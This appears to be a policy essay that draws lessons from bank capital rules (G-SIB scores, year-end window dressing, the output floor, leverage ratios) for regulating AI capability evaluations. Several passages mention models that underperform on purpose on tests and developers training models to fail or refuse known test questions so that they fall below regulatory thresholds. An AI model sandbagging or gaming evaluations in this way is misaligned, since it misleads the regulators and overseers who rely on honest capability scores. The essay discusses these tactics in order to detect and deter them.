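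When several teams test the same model, the regulator should use the highest score rather than the median, which Plosser and Santos used for loans. A bank's honest estimate can be too high or too low, but failed elicitation only makes a model look weaker. If three teams score a model at 40, 55 and 70 on the same test, and the records show that it neither cheated nor recalled the answers in the third team's run, then the model can reach 70 and the other two teams failed to elicit its full ability. The highest score may be partly luck, so the regulator should have the team that got it repeat the test.

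The comparison would also become more informative with each model tested. If the developer and an equally skilled outside team were equally likely to give the lower score, the developer's would be lower on nine or more of ten models only about 1% of the time. A consistent gap might come from bias or from weaker elicitation, but the regulator could correct for it either way. If the gap were much larger for models near a threshold that brings new duties, bias would be the more likely explanation.

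Regulators could also check the testers. Bank supervisors gave several banks the same hypothetical portfolio to assess, but nobody knew the right answer. AI researchers can do better by training a model to hide an ability and then seeing which teams find it. AISI has used such an exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose. A team that misses the hidden ability shouldn't certify other models as safe.

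German banks also had to show that they had used a risk model in their own business before using it for the regulator. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to run safety tests with a setup at least as strong as the one behind their advertised scores. A company could then not advertise a score of 99.9% with one harness and calculate its obligations from a score of 62.7% with another. It should also have to register its tests, marks and treatment of refusals before it sees the results, so that it could not choose whichever version gives the more convenient answer.

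## Scores measured on one date and divided into bands

Even an accurate test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with a score they calculate from year-end figures, because a bank can shrink for a few days in late December and grow back in January. That score is also the closest equivalent in existing law to a weighted capability score. It combines about a dozen different kinds of measurement into one number, and a bank's obligations rise with it.

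### How the systemic-bank score works

The failure of a very large bank can bring down others and leave the state with the bill. The Basel Committee therefore requires extra capital from global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and uses a score to decide which banks these are. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, set out the method in a working paper for the Committee. It has five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

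| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments handled (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Private derivatives contracts, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |
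| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims, foreign liabilities (10% each) |

A euro of payments and a euro of derivatives don't carry the same risk, so adding up the raw amounts would make little sense. The Committee instead converts each indicator into the bank's share of a worldwide total, which covers the 75 largest banks and a few others:

Score = Σ weight × (bank's amount / worldwide total) × 10,000

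A bank with 2% of the total in every category scores 200 points. If the totals covered only the 75 largest banks, their average score would be about 133, just above the 130 points at which a bank counts as a G-SIB. The equal weights look more like a convention than an estimate of how much damage each category could do, so even bank supervisors have accepted a score whose weights aren't based on losses.

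The score puts each G-SIB into a band, and the band sets a surcharge on top of the ordinary capital requirement:

| Score | Surcharge (share of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Banks move between bands. Walker reported in November that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1% (*BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026).

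Suppose a bank has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 232. Its surcharge is 1.5%, or €15 billion. With a score of 229, it would be €10 billion. Suppose also that the bank has 6% of the world's private derivatives contracts, measured by notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments, which is usually far more than either side could lose. Those contracts add 40 points to its score (0.06 × 6.67% × 10,000). If the bank cuts them by a tenth at year-end, its score falls by about 4 points to 228, and it needs €5 billion less capital for at least a year. If capital costs it 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, it saves €250 million a year by briefly reducing its business.

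### Evidence that banks shrink at year-end

This practice is called window dressing. It is hard to prove, because markets are quiet around Christmas anyway and several other rules use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues had confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to mid-2022, covering 97% of the world's private derivatives. From 2016, when the surcharge began to take effect, the banks' derivatives were on average 9% lower at year-end than in the quarters on either side.

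To separate the effect of the score from the seasonal lull, the researchers compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below the edge of a band with the other 55. Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below an edge cut more and more, by over 20% in 2019, while the others hardly changed.

After allowing for differences in size, business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the score led banks just below a band edge to cut their derivatives by an extra 8 percentage points. Those banks had €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra cut was roughly €30 trillion, or about half of the year-end fall. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so an extra cut of anywhere from about €7 trillion to €49 trillion is plausible. Even €7 trillion is striking for an indicator that carries a fifteenth of the score's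 total weight.

The difference between the groups was statistically clear from 2017 to 2019, but not in 2020 and 2021. One reason may be that the groups were fixed for the whole period, and by 2021 fewer of the 15 banks were still near the edge of a band. There was also evidence, though much weaker, of window dressing in repos, a form of short-term secured lending.

Banks just above an edge, like the one in the example, seemed to shrink less than banks just below. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks just above expect supervisors to put them back in the higher band if they drop out of it. Supervisors may override the score, and the conditions for moving a bank down are stricter than those for moving it up. If this explanation is right, the possibility of an override is enough to deter some window dressing.

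An earlier study of EU banks, which Naylor and colleagues summarise, found similar behaviour when it compared year-end scores with estimates for neighbouring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks got lower requirements because their scores dipped at year-end, and three avoided G-SIB status. Banks with stronger capital window-dressed less, just as they were less prone to understate risk in their internal models. Another study used daily repo data and found that G-SIBs near the edge of a band cut back in the last four days of the year, but only on positions that count towards the score. Holidays would not easily explain such a selective cut, although the sample had only six G-SIBs.

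Torstensson and Welz (2023) reviewed the evidence for the European Central Bank in *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework*. They concluded that year-end reporting leads to misleading disclosures and mismeasured risk. Welz also co-wrote the Basel paper, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

Financial industry groups dispute the evidence of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American G-SIBs, compared their scores with those of 29 smaller banks that had no surcharge to avoid. From 2018 to 2023, scores in both groups sometimes rose and sometimes fell between the third and fourth quarters. The Forum saw no clear case of window dressing and pointed to other year-end influences, such as tax planning. IIF (2024), another industry group's response to the Basel Committee, also argued that the evidence was not robust.

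The Forum is right that a year-end fall doesn't prove motive. But its comparison groups all eight G-SIBs together, even though the incentive to window-dress is concentrated among those near the edge of a band. It also measures only the change from the third quarter to the fourth, so a growing bank could window-dress and still show a rise. The Basel paper avoids both problems, and tax planning can't easily explain why one group of banks changed its behaviour after 2016 and the other didn't. The evidence of window-dressing in derivatives is convincing, though less so for any particular American bank.

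### Averages and narrower bands

American G-SIBs calculate a second score and must meet whichever surcharge is higher. The American score replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods, mostly from large investors. It also multiplies most amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by current worldwide totals. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, notes that these scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end.

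The proposal's first remedy is to replace single-date figures with yearly averages. The averages would use values from every business day for items that a bank can change quickly, such as derivatives, and monthly values for items that are slow to change or costly to measure. If the bank in the example cut its derivatives by a tenth for five of 250 business days, its average would fall by only 0.2%, and its score by less than a tenth of a point.

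There is some evidence that averaging works. Some countries calculate the leverage ratio from daily averages, while EU banks could use their quarter-end positions. A study cited by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks pulled out of repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

The second remedy is to make the bands narrower. They would be 20 points wide instead of 100, and each would add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge instead of 0.5:

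| American score | Surcharge now | Surcharge as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving from a score of 329 to 330 would raise required capital by $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Each point would still add the same amount on average, because 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score is the same rate as 0.5 for every 100. Banks near the edge of an old band would gain less from window dressing, but banks in the middle of one, which previously had nothing to gain, would have a small reason to trim their scores. Narrow bands therefore work best when scores are also averaged over time.

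The proposal would also correct the measure of wholesale funding. The Federal Reserve now divides this funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by taking on riskier assets. The new measure would use only the amount of funding. The proposal would also reduce this category's share of the total score from about 30% to the 20% that regulators originally intended. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about no longer dividing by risk-weighted assets, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change. AI developers with different strengths would probably split similarly over the weights in a capability score.

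The American changes are not yet in force. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finalise them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, but the Fed gave no date.

The international reform is further along. In March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on using yearly averages and saw advantages in daily figures. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing and a new consultation on the scoring method. Member countries still have to turn the amendments into law. The Committee had called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 and took eight years to agree on a remedy.

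### Testing a model only at release

An AI developer that wanted a low score could release a model with modest tools and a short limit on thinking time, have it tested, and improve the setup afterwards. Banks do something similar when they shrink for year-end, but they give up some business, whereas the developer only has to delay an upgrade. Many developers would test first and upgrade later without thinking about the rules, because they normally keep improving a product after launch.

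Changes to a model's setup could have a large effect on its score. A new harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than half. A rule based only on the release-day configuration would miss such changes. California's law, for example, requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but much of what makes a model dangerous could come later. A release-day test also comes too late for a model the company has already used internally for months.

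A regulator should use a model's highest score so far rather than average its scores over time, unless the developer has really withdrawn the more capable version. Suppose duties begin at a score of 50, and a model scores 48 at release, 58 after three months, when it gets better tools, and 66 after six months. Its average over the year is 59.5, but for half the year users have a model that scores 66. A bank's average exposure is informative because the bank could fail on any day of the year, whereas an attacker may need only one month of access to a model.

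The regulator also can't wait for the end of the year. Under the American rules, a higher bank surcharge takes effect about a year after it is calculated. The top score on the Epoch index has been rising by 14 points a year, so with a similar delay, the proper duties wouldn't apply to a new model for most of its time at the frontier. A better rule would require a new test whenever the developer makes a listed kind of change, such as further training, new tools or a large increase in thinking time. Occasional unannounced tests would catch unlisted changes and small ones that add up.

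Repeated testing gives developers another way to stay below a cut-off. Suppose a model's true score is 51, the cut-off is 50, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. A single run has a 31% chance of scoring below 50. If the developer can run the test three times and report the lowest result, the chance rises to 67%. Registering each run in advance would prevent this.

Narrow bands would make gaming the score less rewarding, as they would in banking. Choosing the lowest of three runs lowers the reported score by about 1.7 points on average. If duties rise smoothly with the score, the developer avoids only the duties attached to those 1.7 points, but with a single cut-off it could avoid all of them. A smooth rise would also make honest errors less serious. Testing hours and insurance cover can rise in small steps, but a more demanding level of audit or a ban on release can't, so some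 sudden increases would remain.

The Basel study also shows that a good test for bunching would compare developers just below a threshold with those far from it, before and after the law took effect. AI has too few developers for this to work well, since even the daily repo study, with six G-SIBs, was too small to be conclusive. An AI regulator would learn more from a developer's records of when it stopped a training run, and why. The regulator could also use the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. If banks just above an edge hold back because supervisors can overrule the score, developers should respond similarly to a designation power that the Commission visibly uses.

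### Fixed and relative yardsticks in banking

The Basel score measures a bank's share of the worldwide total, so if every bank doubles in size, every score stays the same. The American score uses fixed coefficients from 2012 and 2013, so the same growth would roughly double the scores, except for the wholesale funding component.

The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 to make the score predictable. With fixed coefficients, a bank's score depends only on the bank itself. Under a relative score, a bank's requirement can rise because its competitors have shrunk, and banks that can't temporarily lower their figures for the measurement date look more important when others do.

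The two scores moved roughly in parallel until the end of 2019. Then banks' balance sheets grew quickly during the pandemic, and by the end of 2024 the American scores of the eight G-SIBs had risen by 18% in total, while their Basel scores had fallen by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap to fixed coefficients that don't account for changes in the economy, not to greater systemic risk. It proposes to divide the coefficients once by 1.2, which would bring the total score back to about its 2019 level. After that, the coefficients would fall each year in line with the average growth of the American economy, including inflation, so a bank that grew at the same rate would keep the same score.

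The argument for the one-off cut is a little circular. Unless the relative score is right, the gap between it and the fixed score doesn't show that the fixed score is too high. If all large banks grew riskier together, the relative score would not show it, and the fixed score would be the better warning.

The banks want a larger cut. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a paper published by the Financial Services Forum, would adjust for all economic growth since 2012, which they put at 91%. They compare the average surcharge for American G-SIBs under each approach:

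| Approach | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| American rules now | 2.7% |
| Federal Reserve proposal | 2.3% |
| Full adjustment for growth since 2012 | 1.7% |
| Basel method | 1.4% |

The choice of index greatly affects the score. Campbell and colleagues also calculate that a bank with a constant share of the world market would have seen its American score for size rise by 29%. Dividing by 1.29 would therefore hold that bank's size score steady, while dividing by 1.91 would cut it by about a third. The industry prefers to adjust for the growth of the economy rather than the growth of banking, because that lowers its requirements more.

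Updates also tend to come late. In 2015 the Federal Reserve promised to review the coefficients periodically, but by early December 2026 it hadn't changed them. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the difference between the American and Basel surcharges had reached a new high. Bowman said some of the Federal Reserve's other dollar thresholds had not been updated in four decades, and EconoTimes reports a plan to index them every five years.

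International regulators are also revising a fixed cut-off. Banks with exposures above €200 billion have to report the data used to calculate the Basel score. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) describes a possible increase in the cut-off to €350 billion, which would exempt from reporting 60% of the banks that now report but are not in the main sample.

### What indexing would mean for AI

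A compute threshold is a fixed yardstick, and it covers more models as developers train larger ones. Indexing sounds like the obvious answer, but a regulator first has to decide what the index should hold constant. The table shows where the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be after three years, using invented rates of change:

| What stays constant | Assumed yearly change | Threshold after three years |
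|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest training runs | Largest runs grow fourfold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Cost of reaching the threshold | Computing gets 30% cheaper | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Ability of a model at the threshold | Same ability needs half the compute | 1.25 × 10^24 |

The highest of these thresholds is about 500 times the lowest. California's SB 1047 used two of these ideas in turn. Its early version had a performance test that held ability constant, and the cost condition that replaced it held cost constant. Legislators saw the change as relief for innovators, but it also reversed the direction in which the law's coverage would change over time.

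The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. An older model can therefore stop meeting the definition without becoming less capable, because others have overtaken it. Meanwhile, the compute presumption gradually comes to cover newer and smaller models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today is above the presumption's threshold but probably far from the frontier. Raising the threshold would bring the presumption back in line with the definition, but it would also remove the presumption from models as dangerous as those that originally worried legislators.

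A cut-off on a capability score can likewise be fixed or move with the leading model. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index. A cut-off always set 10 points below the leader would have been 156 at that time, and a model with 162 would have been covered. A year later, with the leader at 180, the cut-off would be 170 and that model would be exempt. A fixed cut-off of 156 would still cover it, along with many cheaper models that later reached the same level.

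Mehta's score combines an absolute measure, compute, with a relative one, autonomy compared with the industry's leader. If every system became twice as autonomous, the scores would not change. A regulator could fix this by assigning the value 1 to a particular system from 2026 and letting later systems score higher. The compute part has the opposite problem, because it keeps rising as training runs grow, even for a system that is falling behind the frontier.

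Whether indexing makes sense depends on whether the danger is relative. For banks it largely is, because a bigger economy can absorb a bigger failure. The danger from hacking is partly relative too, because a model that can exploit the flaws of 2024 becomes less dangerous once defenders have used newer models to find and repair them. A test against systems with current protections adjusts for this automatically, because an old model's score falls as defences improve. A pathogen, however, doesn't become less lethal when a better model comes out, so a biology threshold should stay fixed until there is evidence that defences such as vaccines or the screening of DNA orders have improved enough to justify raising it.

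Relative measures are better suited to deciding which developers get the most attention. A regulator with enough staff to examine ten developers closely could reasonably choose the ten with the most capable models each year, as long as the fixed limits on dangerous abilities still applied to everyone else. It would have to update the list much more often than bank regulators do. At 14 points a year, scores on the Epoch index would rise 70 points in five years, and GPT-5 scores only 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

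## Minimum requirements that self-assessment cannot undercut

Yearly averages and narrow bands help little if a bank can understate the underlying figures. Checking every internal model takes years, so the Basel Committee also limited how far a bank's own estimates can reduce its capital requirement, whether or not a supervisor has found anything wrong with them.

### The output floor

A bank that uses internal models must now calculate its risk-weighted assets a second time under the standardised approach. It then uses the larger of two numbers:

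Risk-weighted assets = max(internal figure, 0.725 × standardised figure)

Suppose a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standardised approach produces 100. The floor raises the bank's figure to 72.5, which raises its capital requirement, at 8%, from 4.0 to 5.8. If the models had produced 80, the floor would have had no effect. A bank can still reduce its capital requirement by modelling its risks, but by at most 27.5% of the standardised requirement.

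The Committee arrived at the 72.5% floor by negotiation. In 2016 it consulted on a floor between 60% and 90%. Several European countries resisted because their banks held large portfolios of mortgages that had rarely caused losses and had very low modelled risk weights. According to press reports in 2017, most members would accept 75%, France held out for 70%, and the Committee settled on the midpoint. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* calls the floor perhaps the most contentious piece of Basel III and reports that the dispute over its level delayed the agreement by a year.

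An immediate floor of 72.5% would have forced the bank in the example to find 45% more capital, so the Committee phased it in. A&O Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* (2017) describes a five-year timetable starting in January 2022, which the pandemic delayed by a year. By October 2025 the floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, though often at a lower starting level, according to the Basel Committee (2025). EU law set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with easier treatment of some mortgages and unrated companies until the end of 2032. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose to start at 60% on 1 January 2027 and apply the full 72.5% from 2030. In December 2026, the example bank would therefore need 4.4 of capital in the EU, while a British bank would not yet face a floor.

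As the floor rises, it will determine the capital requirement for more banks. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a Risk.net article, cites Basel Committee figures that put the share at almost a quarter by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

### What the floor leaves unsolved

A floor raises low figures, whether or not they are honest. Suppose a bank's standardised figure is 100, which makes the floor 72.5. If its risks justify a figure of 90 but its models give 77, it has understated its risk by about as much as the German banks did for a typical borrower, and the floor has no effect. Another bank with the same standardised figure holds very safe mortgages and honestly calculates 60, but it has to use 72.5. The floor limits the damage from the worst models, but a bank with a moderate bias and ordinary assets can still benefit from understating its risk.

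It also changes which loans a bank prefers. Take two company loans of 100, both with a standardised weight of 100%:

| Borrower | Internal weight | Capital if the internal model decides | Capital if the floor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound company | 30% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Shaky company | 90% | 7.2 | 5.8 |

For a bank well below the floor, the sound loan now requires more than twice as much capital as before, while the shaky one requires less. Basel I created the same incentive to favour riskier loans. Basel III's standardised weights are finer than those of 1988, which leaves banks less room to act on it, but in most countries the floor is too new for good evidence on whether they are doing so.

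A bank whose internal figure is already below the minimum saves no capital by cutting that figure from 50 to 45. This removes the reason to cheat, but also part of the reason to pay for the good data and skilled staff that improve its estimates. The bank may still keep its models up to date for setting interest rates, but supervisors had hoped that capital rules would give it a second reason to do so.

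Finally, any mistake in the standardised approach carries over to the floor. If the regulator gives Greek government bonds a weight of zero, 72.5% of zero is still zero. Banking Dive also quotes an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank regulator, who doubted that a complex standardised formula could accurately measure operational risk, meaning losses from things like fraud and failed systems.

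### The leverage ratio and the case for simple rules

The leverage ratio doesn't use risk weights. Basel III requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, and counts only the higher-quality kinds of capital. The bank with 100 each of government bonds, mortgages and company loans needs 9. Its weighted requirement is 12, so the leverage ratio makes no difference. If it swaps all its company loans for government bonds, the weighted requirement falls to 4, but the leverage ratio still requires 9. With minimums of 8% and 3%, and ignoring the different kinds of capital, the leverage ratio requires more capital than the weighted rule whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5%.

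Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for relying more on such rules. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, written with Vasileios Madouros, he pointed out that a dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, not by solving equations of motion. Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel III was 616, and Haldane thought much of the extra detail made the rules worse. A formula with many estimated parameters fits past data closely, partly by fitting chance patterns, and then predicts badly when conditions change. The extra detail also gives banks more ways to game the rules.

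Haldane's main evidence came from about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. Their leverage ratios helped predict which of them would fail in the crisis, but their risk-weighted ratios didn't. In a 2014 Bank of England paper, David Aikman and colleagues got a similar result with 116 banks. This is impressive given how much work had gone into the weights, but the evidence comes from one crisis, in which assets with low weights did unusually badly. An earlier study of American banks, by Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani, found that simple ratios predicted failure about as well as weighted ones over a year or two, but that weighted ones tended to do better over longer periods. Most of Haldane's banks also faced no legal minimum for leverage at the time, so their leverage ratios may have predicted failure well partly because nobody was trying to manipulate them.

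The standard reply to Haldane is that a rule without weights rewards risk-taking. The bank that moved into government bonds has risk-weighted assets of 50 and needs 9 of capital because of the leverage ratio. It could swap 62.5 of those bonds for company loans without needing more capital, since 8% of 112.5 is also 9. Beyond that point the weighted rule requires more capital, which is a good argument for having both rules.

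Banks did react this way, though not dramatically. Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan compared the largest American banks, which faced a new leverage requirement, with somewhat smaller ones that didn't. The covered banks shifted towards riskier, higher-yielding securities from about 2014, when regulators finalised the rule, well before it took effect. The researchers found little sign that the banks' overall risk had increased. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang studied European banks and also found more risk-taking among those with thin capital, but judged that the extra capital more than made up for it.

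Loosening the requirement also affects banks' behavior. American regulators eased the leverage requirement for the biggest banks in November 2025. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said banks were using the extra room to hold more US government bonds.

Haldane wanted the leverage ratio to count at least as much as risk weights, which he did not propose to abolish. The evidence since then supports roughly that position.

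### The American withdrawal from internal models

The largest American banks already have a stricter floor than Basel's. They calculate their capital ratios with internal models and again with the standardised approach, and the lower ratio counts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains. This amounts to a floor of 100%, because a model can raise a bank's requirement but can't reduce it below the standardised one. Banks therefore gain little from the modelling.

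On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies proposed ending the double calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a single "expanded risk-based approach" for the largest banks, with weights that depend on facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value. These banks would no longer use internal models for credit and operational risk. According to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Basel III the Expanded Risk Based Approach*, the agencies found in their review that limited data and subjective estimates of extreme losses had produced unwarranted differences between banks, and that two sets of ratios added complexity without enough benefit.

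Banks could still use models for market risk. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) links this exception to the high-frequency data available for trading. The exception is sensible because supervisors can backtest trading models far better than credit models.

The proposal also leaves room for the banks' judgement in credit risk. A loan to a company that the bank's own rating system classes as investment grade would get a weight of 65%, compared with 100% in today's standardised approach. On a loan of 100, that rating would reduce the capital required by 2.8. The rating system has to meet validation standards, and regulators had few alternatives because American law doesn't let them rely on credit rating agencies. But a bank would have a strong reason to rate companies near the investment-grade threshold generously.

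Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the end of credit-risk models the proposal's most significant departure from the Basel agreement and noted that it makes American requirements higher than those abroad. Governor Michael Barr, who cast the Federal Reserve's only vote against the proposal, was more worried about departures that lower requirements. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 of these and feared a "race to the bottom" among countries.

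One of his objections concerns market risk, where the proposal drops the output floor and turns the standardised figure into a ceiling:

| Internal model | Standardised figure | With a 72.5% floor | With the standardised figure as a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

The cap lets a bank use its own risk figure or the regulator's, whichever is lower. This seems hard to defend as a safeguard against self-assessment, even if the new models are better than the old ones. The agencies answer the general charge of weakness by saying that the new market-risk rules would, by themselves, raise requirements.

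Barr's other objection is about how the two backstops interact. Suppose a bank's weighted requirement falls from 12 to 8. If its leverage requirement is 9, its actual requirement falls only to 9. If regulators have already cut the leverage requirement to 7, its actual requirement falls to 8. Supporters of the 2025 leverage change had said that it would have little effect because the weighted rules were strong. Barr calculated that, because of that change, the new proposals would cut the largest banking groups' requirements by an extra 0.6 percentage points, and those of their deposit-taking subsidiaries by an extra 2.3. In total, he put the reduction for global systemically important banks at 6%, or $60 billion.

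In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff defended the overall level of capital requirements under the proposals. They estimated that the proposals and related changes to stress tests would lower the largest banks' requirements by 4.8%, and expected those requirements to stay at least as strict as before the pandemic. They thought bank failures might become more likely, but not materially.

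As of early December 2026, these are still proposals. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on 1 December that Michelle Bowman expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule by the end of the year.

### A floor under the developer's own score

An AI regulator could copy the output floor almost word for word. The developer tests its model, an outside team tests it too, and the obligations follow

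Score that counts = max(developer's score, 0.725 × outside score)

If the developer reports 40 and the outside test gives 80, the score is 58. If the developer instead reports 65, its own score counts.

The 27.5% discount is a poor fit for outside tests of AI. Banks get a discount because a standardised weight is a rough average for a whole class of borrowers, and a bank may have good grounds for thinking that its own are safer. But success on an outside test without cheating proves the ability, whatever the developer measured. With the discount, a developer that honestly measured 80 could report 58 without penalty. The existing American rule, which sets the floor at 100%, is a better precedent for a well-run outside test.

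It would be better to test the safeguards that the outside team had switched off, and give credit for the ones that work, than to take 27.5% off every score as an allowance for them. The drawback of a 100% floor is that a developer's own tests could only add to its duties, so it would have no reason to look for abilities. The regulator would have to require those tests and penalise missed abilities.

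A percentage floor also needs a scale with a true zero, which the Epoch index lacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it, and 72.5% of that is 120, ten points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. No developer would report a score that low, so the floor would never apply. On such a scale, the floor for the developer's score should be a fixed number of points below the outside score, such as three.

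The output floor also applies to a bank's total, which would be a mistake for AI:

| | Cyber | Biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's score | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Outside score | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 72.5% of outside score | 65 | 29 | 94 |

The developer's total score is above the floor, even though its cyber score is a third of what outside evaluators found. Biology safeguards don't stop hacking, so the floor has to apply to each domain separately.

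### What to use as the standard measure

Bank regulators had a standardised approach before they had a floor. AI regulators would have to choose one, and there are three obvious candidates:

| Measure | Cost | How a developer could lower it | Relevance to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low | Distil a larger model; rely on reasoning and tools | Weak |
| Public test | Low | Train the model to fail or refuse the known questions | Fair, until the test saturates |
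| Secret outside test | High to build, modest to run | Limit the testers' access | Strong, if the test is realistic |

One advantage of training compute is that a model can't lower it by holding back when it recognises a test. Compute is the closest thing AI has to a leverage ratio because it counts every operation alike. It is similarly flawed because it would reward developers for getting more dangerous ability out of each operation. To use compute as a floor, the regulator would also need to estimate the score that a given amount normally produces. That estimate would be far too low for a small model distilled from a large one.

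Public tests are cheap to run, and they seem better suited to setting a floor than to ranking models on a leaderboard. Contamination usually makes scores too high, but a floor that is too high errs on the side of safety. Because the developer now wants a low score, it may train the model to fail or refuse those particular questions. A regulator could check for this at little cost by rewording them. If the model fails the published versions but passes the reworded ones, someone has probably trained it to do so.

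A secret test is much harder to prepare for. AISI's Zero Energy network was slow to build but cheap to run, so the cost per model falls as more models take the test. The latest models have already beaten it, however, and the institute will need a harder one. Secrecy also creates a legal problem, because a developer may face expensive duties based on a test it can't inspect, and some tests contain faulty questions. The regulator could let an independent reviewer hear appeals, and could publish the questions once the test is no longer useful, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

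A secret test probably has to set the floor for the most dangerous abilities, with the amount of compute determining which models must take it. A public test would be good enough for less strict requirements, where a developer has less to gain from cheating.

Haldane's argument applies to the weights inside the standard measure. Experts could disagree widely about how much weight to give biology relative to cyber, and more elaborate modelling won't settle that without more data. Equal weights, as in the Basel score for systemic banks, would be crude, but a developer couldn't use its own model to lower them.

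### Mehta's tables and double disclosure

Mehta bases his answer to gaming directly on the output floor. His main score multiplies compute by autonomy and reach, and a developer could lower it by choosing low values for the last two. He therefore proposes standard factor tables, written rules that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way to assign those values. The score calculated with these tables would serve as the floor.

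Suppose the tables give his Model X the central values, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, while its developer claims 0.40 and 0.05. The developer's score is then 6 × 10^24, and the standard score is 3.15 × 10^25. If the floor used the same percentage as the bank rules, it would be 2.3 × 10^25, nearly four times the developer's score.

The tables don't exist yet, and Mehta leaves them to a pilot project. It would be easy to test whether they work by giving ten evaluators the same description of a system and comparing their scores. A table that awards points for features such as permanent memory or internet access would probably produce close agreement, but it would also show developers which features to leave out to lower their scores.

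Mehta also wants a small minimum value for reach in any model above a certain capability. Otherwise a very capable model in a sealed environment would score near zero because its reach was near zero, even though someone could connect it to other systems within a day. The leverage ratio similarly made banks hold some capital against government bonds with a risk weight of zero.

Mehta's other proposal is dual disclosure, in which the developer reports its own score next to the standard one. Banks have to do this too. WOCCU, the international credit unions' association, notes that the 2017 agreement requires them to disclose their standardised figures. Dual disclosure seems easier to adopt than the floor, because nobody has to agree on a percentage. A developer that reports 40 next to an outside score of 80 would be expected to explain the gap, whatever the law requires. Mehta also proposes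 letting third parties audit the factors and penalising material misreporting. These measures matter because publication alone works only if somebody reacts.

### Dangers that begin at a particular ability

Suppose a model scoring 75 in biology can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one scoring 70 can't, and strict limits on access begin at 75. The developer reports a score of 40, and the outside test gives 80. The percentage floor produces a score of 58, so the limits don't apply, even though the outside test showed that the model has the ability they were written for.

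A bank that should hold 8 units of capital is still safer with 5.8 than with 4.0, because each unit absorbs some losses. By contrast, the safeguards required for an AI model that scores 58 may include nothing against an ability that first appears at a score of 75. For this kind of danger, the limits should apply if either test finds the ability. Mehta's scheme could accommodate this rule because it combines gradually rising requirements with hard triggers that tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a declared threshold in a dangerous-capability test.

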